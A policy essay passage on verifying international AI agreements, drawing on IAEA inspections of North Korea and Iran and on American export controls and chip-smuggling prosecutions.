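Harack and colleagues single out detailed rules on mobile AI devices, especially weapons, as extremely difficult to verify. They expect only limited success even after five years of work, partly for technical reasons and partly because governments would not accept the inspections.

Suppose a treaty allows drones that steer themselves but requires a person to approve each attack. Inspectors can learn almost nothing from the outside of a drone, because it can use the same camera, radio and small computer whether or not it waits for approval. They have to read the software to find the part that waits for approval, then make sure that no other part skips this step, for instance when the enemy jams the radio. An army would most want the drone to carry on alone when its radio is jammed, so inspectors have to check the behaviour that the army has most reason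 to keep secret.

Reading the code is not enough if a neural network chooses the targets, because nobody can tell from the network's weights how it will behave. The inspector would have to test it on many images and situations. Those tests would show which vehicles the drone recognises, at what distance, and what kind of camouflage fools it. An enemy with the results could protect its tanks. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off in arms control generally, but it is especially severe here because the inspector needs nearly the same information that an enemy needs to defeat the weapon.

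A successful inspection would also go out of date almost at once, because an army could load different software an hour later. The army might own tens of thousands of drones spread over many bases, and drones, unlike data centres, can be moved easily. To check again, inspectors would have to find the drones, open them, and confirm that each still ran the approved version.

Outsiders can still examine a drone without its owner's consent once it has crashed. Ukraine, for example, reported finding an Nvidia computer in a crashed Russian drone. Wreckage may show what the hardware could do and, if the memory survived, perhaps what software it carried. But by then the weapon is already in use, and one recovered drone is weak evidence about other drones.

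## North Korea and Iran under nuclear inspection

Nobody has yet inspected a hostile government's AI. The closest experience comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is among those who have suggested the agency as a model for governing AI. The IAEA has more experience with unwilling states than any other inspectorate, much of it from North Korea and Iran.

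### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to declare all its nuclear material and say where it is. IAEA inspectors then visit, measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. These checks are called safeguards, and at their centre is a piece of bookkeeping:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

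The amount of uranium unaccounted for should be zero, apart from small measurement errors, because uranium does not appear or disappear by itself. Between visits, seals and cameras give inspectors "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material is. If the record is interrupted, inspectors have to find and measure all the material again.

When a state does not cooperate, the IAEA's 35-country board can vote to find it in non-compliance. The agency's statute then requires the board to report the finding to the UN Security Council. The agency itself cannot punish the state, so any punishment depends on the Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

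Nuclear safeguards originally focused on declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, an extra agreement that gives inspectors much easier access to undeclared sites. Baker knows of no major failure where it applies. But states with something to hide can decline the protocol, so its record has the selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom saw in treaties generally. North Korea never accepted it. Iran never ratified it but applied it for two periods, which ended in 2006 and 2021.

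### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel just once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

Inspectors wiped surfaces at the separation plant in Yongbyon and had laboratories analyse the dust. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium at a rate of nearly 5% a year. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste that North Korea presented also did not match its plutonium. There had to be more plutonium somewhere, but the inspectors could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms.

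Examining the waste itself could have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea seemed to have hidden some, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, its procedure for visiting undeclared sites. North Korea refused, saying that these were ordinary military sites and that an impartial agency should not act on pictures from a country still formally at war with North Korea. In March it announced that it was leaving the treaty, citing a large American and South Korean military exercise as a nuclear threat.

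The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council the same day. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but never allowed the special inspection. The following spring it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor without letting inspectors set any aside for testing. The rods' positions were the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made, and that evidence was lost because North Korea unloaded them without recording where each had been.

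### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea ended this crisis with a political bargain, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its small reactor, the separation plant and a fuel factory, and stopped building two much larger reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, and the 8,000 rods went into sealed storage. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. Both governments also promised to move towards normal relations.

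The bargain put off the hardest question by not requiring North Korea to account for its missing plutonium until a significant part of the new reactors was complete, just before the key nuclear components were to arrive. The project never reached that stage. It was years late, a delay North Korea blamed on Washington, and builders poured the first concrete for a reactor only in August 2002.

In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb that inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. North Korea denied admitting this. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, and in December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and sent the inspectors home.

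On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced for the second time that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X allows a party to leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, on three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea cited American hostility, pointing to President Bush's inclusion of the country in an "axis of evil". It also claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it took effect. Many governments rejected this claim, but the treaty's members have never formally decided whether North Korea is still a party.

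The IAEA board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council again in February 2003. The Council ordered sanctions under Chapter VII only after the country tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, but they had to leave in 2009 and have not been back since.

The Agreed Framework still kept the rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs, under seal for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two large reactors. The freeze held where inspectors were present, and as far as anyone knows, North Korea cheated only at other sites.

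### Iran's secret sites and the 2015 deal

Iran's case began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5%, and bombs need about 90%.

Iran replied that it had not yet been obliged to declare Natanz. This was a reasonable argument, because the rule it then followed required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had also imported uranium and experimented with it in secret, which clearly broke the rules. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favour. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions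 when Iran continued.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran could continue some uranium enrichment under closer monitoring than it had accepted before.

| Subject | Term of the 2015 deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | at most 3.67% | 15 years |
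| Stock of enriched uranium | at most 300 kg, counted as uranium hexafluoride gas | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Making of key centrifuge parts | IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

A secret enrichment plant would need thousands of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could limit the risk of such a plant by watching the workshops that made centrifuge parts, without searching the whole country. The same reasoning applies to tracking AI chips from the factory.

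The deal also set a 24-day limit on disputes over suspicious sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had 7 days to decide, and Iran then had 3 days to comply. No party had a veto and five votes were enough, so the United States, its three European allies and the EU could together outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Critics thought 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site before inspectors arrived. This was less of a problem for nuclear work, because uranium dust is very hard to remove. According to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a hawkish American think tank, the IAEA's board later accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" where inspectors still found uranium particles. Someone hiding an AI project could erase its records in minutes and carry out the servers the same night,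 so a 24-day deadline in an AI treaty would give them ample time to get rid of the evidence.

From January 2016 the agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018. As Wasil recounts, the Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and that its inspections were too weak. The United States reimposed sanctions, and Iran lost most of what it had gained by complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

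Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had the nuclear deal's cameras and other monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had therefore lost its record of how many centrifuges and parts Iran had made, and that it will not be able to restore it. Inspectors could no longer rule out a spare set of centrifuges at another site, three years before Natanz was bombed.

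### The uranium nobody has seen since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, because since 2019 Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at several undeclared places. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA pulled out all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

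The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) gives the last known figures for Iran's stockpile. When the attacks began, Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. At 60%, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock could yield about ten. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*), but nobody from the agency has seen it since the attacks.

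In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections and for reporting on the bombed sites. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding full cooperation, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated after ten weeks.

Since then inspectors have had to rely largely on what outsiders can see. In February 2026 commercial satellite pictures showed them regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but they could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where the plant is.

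### The referral of September 2026

The statute required the board to report the 2025 finding to the Security Council, but the board put this off at five meetings in a row to give Iran time. At the fifth, in June 2026, it passed a resolution, also called *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In it, the board restated its 2025 finding of non-compliance, though some accounts treat this resolution as the original finding. The board added that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.

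On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had proposed the text, argued in a joint statement that more patience would change nothing. Iran had allowed no inspections in the three months since the June resolution, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

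The referral imposes no new sanctions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), and Russia or China could veto further Council measures. Both countries joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis, which Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) takes as a sign that the Council is unlikely to act. The Council did discuss Iran on 27 October. An AFP report in Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), described the referral as largely symbolic. The earlier UN sanctions had already returned in 2025, though Russia and China do not recognise them.

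In 2006 the same procedure had led to sanctions within a year. The rules had not changed by 2026, but Moscow and Beijing had.

Syria also depended on a patron. It joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, under threat of American attack, and gave up a large declared stockpile. Inspectors later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Wasil notes that Russian support blocked stronger action in the Security Council.

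### Iran's case and the Western reply

Iran set out its argument most fully on the day of the referral, in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). Najafi, Iran's ambassador, told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". He said the IAEA had stopped its own work and withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons, so it could hardly blame Iran for making the same judgement. He also said that the attacks had caused the loss of continuity of knowledge, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material in all its years of inspections. He objected that the resolution's chief sponsor was the country bombing Iran.

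He also cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 61 lets a state suspend a duty that has become temporarily impossible to perform, and Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Iran never ratified the convention, but many lawyers regard these articles as customary international law, so Iran can still invoke them. Courts very rarely accept such arguments. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected both when Hungary tried to use them to get out of a treaty on building dams.

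Iran holds that inspection must come with a wider settlement. Arms Control Today reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

The four Western powers accept that the attacks disrupted inspections, but say the attacks no longer prevent them. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), they cite the IAEA's view that "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" keeps inspectors out of the damaged sites. They add that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

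Neither side had changed its position by the board's November meeting. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and the four powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had told the agency that talks on inspection could not go ahead while the American president was publicly threatening more attacks. Its foreign ministry said that cooperation would not improve as long as the situation lasted, but that Iran would meet its treaty obligations while it remained a party (Xinhua, *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances*, 2026). That wording leaves open the possibility of withdrawal. Sputnik's *Russia, China, Iran Call Dialogue Only Way to Resolve Situation* (2026) reported the three countries' joint position. The IAEA suggested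 "technical and gradual measures" to get inspectors back in, which seems the most practical of the current proposals.

Iran's argument is weak in places. The attacks cannot explain the finding of 12 June 2025, because they came later. Nor do they explain why inspectors have been kept out of undamaged sites, and the IAEA lists thirteen declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not hit. Bushehr especially undermines the argument, because inspectors worked there in early June 2026 even though Iran had reported attacks on the plant's grounds four times in March and April.

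Iran has a better case on the enriched uranium than the Western reply allows. The four powers address rubble and radiation, but Iran is also worried about what inspectors would reveal. An inspector who finds the uranium will report its location, which two governments that have bombed Iran twice want to know. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme, and Iran complained about this in a letter to the agency. This is an unusually clear example of the problem Coe and Vaynman described. Iran may be hiding a weapons option, protecting its uranium from attack, or both, and outsiders cannot tell which.

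### Which step failed

| Step | North Korea from 1992 | Iran from 2002 | Iran from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | false | incomplete | incomplete, then no reports on the bombed sites |
| Inspection | caught the lie, then lost access | missed the secret sites until exiles named them | weakened from 2021, nearly stopped in 2025 |
| Finding of non-compliance | within two months of the refused special inspection | after three years | after six years of unanswered questions |
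| Report to the Council | same day | about four months later | fifteen months later |
| Council action | an appeal, then no sanctions until the 2006 test | sanctions | a meeting |

Detection worked better than enforcement. A few dust samples exposed North Korea's false declaration, and Baker found that none of the weapons programmes inspectors missed produced a bomb before it was discovered or abandoned. Access was the weakest point in both countries, because inspectors who were refused entry could only report the refusal. The trouble with the Iran deal, though, began outside the inspection system, when the United States withdrew while Iran was complying.

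The delays would matter even more for AI, because a developer could train and publish several frontier models in the fifteen months the board took to pass on a finding it had already made.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Baker is fairly optimistic about applying this experience to AI. He argues that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than tasks that nuclear inspectors have managed. States have accepted visits to very sensitive sites before, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Strong inspection systems also grew out of weak ones, so he recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and extending it later. This is sensible advice for states that are willing to begin, but his comparison concerns thousands of specialised chips and assumes that inspectors have access.

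AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and a bomb cannot be made without one of them. The bookkeeping equation works because every kilogram that leaves one place has to turn up in another. Inspectors could use the same equation for chips, counting the factory's output as additions and broken chips as removals, but it fails for a model's weights because someone can copy them without reducing the original stock.

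Copying also makes AI models harder than uranium to account for once inspectors lose track of them. If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh the uranium, compare it with 440.9 kg and learn how much was missing, provided that it had survived the bombing in measurable form. If they lost track of a banned model and later found it on a server in Tehran, they would not know how many other copies existed. A state that surrendered one copy could not prove that it had kept no others, even if that was true.

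Inspectors of AI hardware would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because chips become outdated. The uranium that Iran had in 2025 will be just as useful to a bomb-maker in 2050. A missing stock of chips falls further behind the frontier each year, so early gaps in an inspectorate's records would gradually matter less if it tracked all new production. Old chips do not become harmless, though, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. North Korea could still eventually reach a given dangerous capability on chips that inspectors had lost track of years before, even if the chips' age helped keep it from matching the best American or Chinese models.

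## Export controls on AI chips

Under export controls, a government lists certain goods and technology, then bans companies from selling them to some countries or requires a licence for each sale. Unlike inspections, these controls don't need the target government's permission. They suit AI chips because so few companies can make them.

### The suppliers and the American rules

Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on three companies, two South Korean and one American, for nearly all its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. China designs its own processors but has struggled to make enough of this memory. The think tank IFP notes that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and is made by TSMC.

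American law would not normally apply to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. But under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or tools, as practically every advanced chip factory does. The United States began applying the rule to advanced AI chips in October 2022. It still applies worldwide after the latest revision in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

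An exporter that applies for a licence must say who will use the chips and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse, set conditions, or send an officer later to check that the goods are where they should be. How strict BIS is depends on the destination and on politics. In January 2026, BIS began considering licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a better version of the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the change could allow up to a million chips.

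North Korea and Iran are under near-total embargoes. The United States requires a licence to send North Korea almost anything except food and medicine, and it bans nearly all exports to Iran. A 2017 Security Council resolution also forbids all UN members from selling North Korea machinery or electrical equipment, including computers. Anyone who sends a server with Nvidia chips to either country is therefore already breaking the law. A stricter rule would add little, because the hard part is detecting the sale.

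### Following a diverted shipment

The largest American prosecution shows how a restricted server can get past every check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, describes the charges against a broker, a manager in the Taiwan office of the American server maker Supermicro, and Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

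The scheme needed a buyer that was allowed to have the chips. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false documents naming it as the final user. A seller who relies on a customer's paperwork will miss this. By contrast, Hao Global, a Texas company that moved $160 million of chips, had "virtually no assets or resources", according to a prosecutor quoted by Dennis (2026) in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. Selling to a front company inside the United States is also not an export, so the seller needs no licence. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips on to firms in Southeast Asia.

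A manufacturer can audit its customers, as Supermicro did. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) summarizes the indictment's allegations. The Taiwan manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor in 2024. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, the defendants filled the buyer's warehouses with dummy servers that looked real but did not work. The audit counted 2,107 units in three warehouses while Supermicro's compliance employee was elsewhere, at entertainment paid for by the buyer.

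By then the real servers had gone to China. A shipping company had repacked them in unmarked boxes, so customs officers in the transit country had little information beyond the declaration. Hao Global labelled its chips "adapter modules". Trade statistics sometimes reveal afterwards what officers missed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries record the same trade in different ways, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of $3.2 billion.

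A BIS officer visited in December 2025 for the last check. According to Gerut, the broker brought out the dummies again, used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, and introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations. Switching on a few of the servers would probably have revealed that they were dummies.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his own companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, and for customers in China. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radars.

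| Case | Announced | Route | What prosecutors say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers stopped |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | chips mislabelled and shipped abroad | $160 million of H100s and H200s |
| Supermicro employees | March 2026 | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted within weeks |
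| Earthmade, California | October 2026 | Malaysia | about $300 million of servers |

Checks on buyers sometimes work. In another case from March 2026, involving a buyer in Thailand, Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and got no chips from the company (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

BIS has few people to enforce these controls. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, put its enforcement unit at 299 positions and $122 million for 2026. That budget is about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Only 25 of the unit's officials work abroad, and they cover every controlled product, not just chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gives an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. Kessler asked for $301 million,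 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. Penalties rose faster than staff, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but someone still has to find a violation before BIS can impose a fine.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

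Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each probably sells. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. They are not fully independent, because some chips appear in both sets of evidence. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

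Other estimates are lower but overlap. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers warned that sellers' stock figures were probably unreliable.

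These totals are for China, but they matter for North Korea too. Sixteen H100s would be about 0.002% of the smuggled total, and 10,000 would be 1.5%. One of the smugglers in Epoch AI's list was a college student with six A100s. Epoch AI notes that Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States controls, so a North Korean trader may be able to buy from a Chinese dealer without deceiving an American exporter. The trader would then have to get the chips across the border.

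### What has reached Iran and North Korea

Little is documented about AI chips reaching North Korea or Iran. All four prosecutions in the table concern China, and the report of GPUs crossing into North Korea did not show that they were data-centre chips. The evidence is better for older and more ordinary computer equipment.

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to sending American equipment to Iran. It also admitted making 283 shipments of controlled goods, including servers and microprocessors, to North Korea. ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. Gerut reports that Supermicro exported servers, motherboards and computer cases to Iran on six occasions between 2001 and 2003 through a distributor in Dubai. Supermicro paid about $455,000 in three settlements, and a sentencing memo described the fines as "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

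*Iran's Guards Used UAE Company to Buy Military Satellite Equipment* (Johnson, Cook and Sevastopulo, 2026) traced 1.8 tonnes of satellite antenna equipment that went from Shanghai to Dubai as recently as August 2025. An Iranian ship then carried the container to Bandar Abbas while broadcasting a false position. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* expects the Dubai route to close after the 2026 war and Iran to turn to Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China.

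Two servers could make the same journey as a container of antennas. But the lack of documented AI chip shipments may also mean that neither government has tried very hard to get them. Iran got satellite pictures from China without owning the chips that could help analyse them, and both countries can download models trained by others.

### Renting chips abroad

Customers can rent chips instead of smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Chinese companies could generally use such chips legally outside China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that they trained models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

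In November 2026, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that rents "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these places, and it tells data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

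Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure on which an H100 scores about 15,800. That is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Running at half their maximum speed, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft, in about a month. A data centre could therefore rent a Chinese company enough chips for such a run without a licence under this rule. The threshold is reasonable for slowing China's frontier developers, which is what BIS designed it to do, but it would not stop a customer who wants sixteen chips.

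American companies are not allowed to knowingly serve North Korean or Iranian customers at any scale, but such customers would use another name. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, a common price in 2025, renting sixteen H100s costs about $29,000 a month, far less than buying and smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs something like banks' "know your customer" checks to enforce its existing rules and to learn how people get around them. The supplier can at least cut off a customer it catches, as with hosted models.

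### Earlier export controls

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris that operated from 1950 to 1994. Each member could veto a sale to the Soviet bloc. The CIA estimated in 1985 that the Soviet Union was four to six years behind the West in microelectronics, down from ten to twelve years a decade earlier. Central planning caused part of that gap, so the figures are an upper limit on CoCom's effect. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet navy's suppliers advanced milling machines and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. The export papers described simpler machines. A whistleblower told CoCom about the sales in 1985, after the machines had arrived.

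CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is weaker. Members can't veto each other's sales, and changes to the control lists need consensus. Russia is a member, and Wasil and colleagues recount that other members have accused it of blocking updates. The American chip rules therefore rest on national law and on agreements with a few allies.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its most damaging failure began in 1975, when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. He built a network of suppliers for Pakistan's bomb, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran bought its first drawings and parts in 1987 but did not run a working set of centrifuges at Natanz until 2006. Controls explain some of those nineteen years, but so do poor management and a suspension that Iran negotiated with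 European governments. Libya had not got that far when, in October 2003, Western governments had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts on board, made by a Malaysian factory and forwarded by Dubai traders. Libya gave up its programme two months later.

Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The regime helped end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. North Korea was outside the regime and had already copied Soviet Scud missiles that it got from Egypt. It became a supplier, and Iran's Shahab-3, first tested in 1998, was based on a North Korean design. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, thirty years after the controls began.

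All three regimes probably delayed determined governments by years, but none stopped them permanently. The regimes also controlled equipment that becomes obsolete far more slowly than AI chips. A centrifuge drawing from 1987 was still useful in 2006.

### How much time denial buys

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, close to the threefold fall MIRI cites. At the threefold rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, which sixteen H100s could do in under three weeks.

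The same arithmetic gives the delay for a state that can get only a certain number of chips. If it can devote its whole cluster to one training run for a year, then

years of delay = log(compute needed today ÷ compute it can manage in a year) ÷ log 3.

| Chips the state has | Largest one-year run | Delay for a 10^24 FLOP system | Delay for a 10^26 FLOP system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 years | 5.4 years |
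| 160 H100s | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | none | 3.3 years |
| 1,600 H100s | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | none | 1.3 years |

The year of training is in addition to these delays. Having ten times as many chips shortens the delay by about two years, so a single smuggled shipment can matter. The 400 A100s in the Florida case equal 126 H100s by Epoch AI's count. A state with only those chips would have faced a delay of 3.6 years for a 10^26 FLOP system, compared with 5.4 years for a state with only sixteen H100s.

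The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which would change the 5.4 years to between about 3.6 and 10. Their data also end in 2023, and leading laboratories have since become more secretive, so a sanctioned state may not learn the best methods as soon as they are developed. Some improvements may work only in very large training runs. However, a state that downloads a published model does not have to wait.

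By the time North Korea could train a model at the level of 2025, the leaders would be far ahead. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the aim is to keep a military lead, that gap may be enough. But if a particular capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, such as helping to design a biological weapon, the controls only delay the danger by the years shown in the table, and governments have to use that time to prepare defences.

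### Domestic substitutes and Chinese suppliers

The usual objection is that controls create the competitor they are supposed to prevent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the American controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. Chinese customers who might lose access to Nvidia's chips have good reason to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on developing better ones.

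Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips, through a large state investment fund set up in 2014, and that the controls also cover the tools and memory needed to make substitutes. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold millions. The evidence so far favors the defenders, but their argument weakens the longer the controls last, because Chinese companies have more time to learn to make the restricted products themselves.

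North Korea and Iran have no comparable chip industry to build up. They would turn to Chinese chips instead, and once China can make enough good ones, Beijing will decide whether to withhold them.

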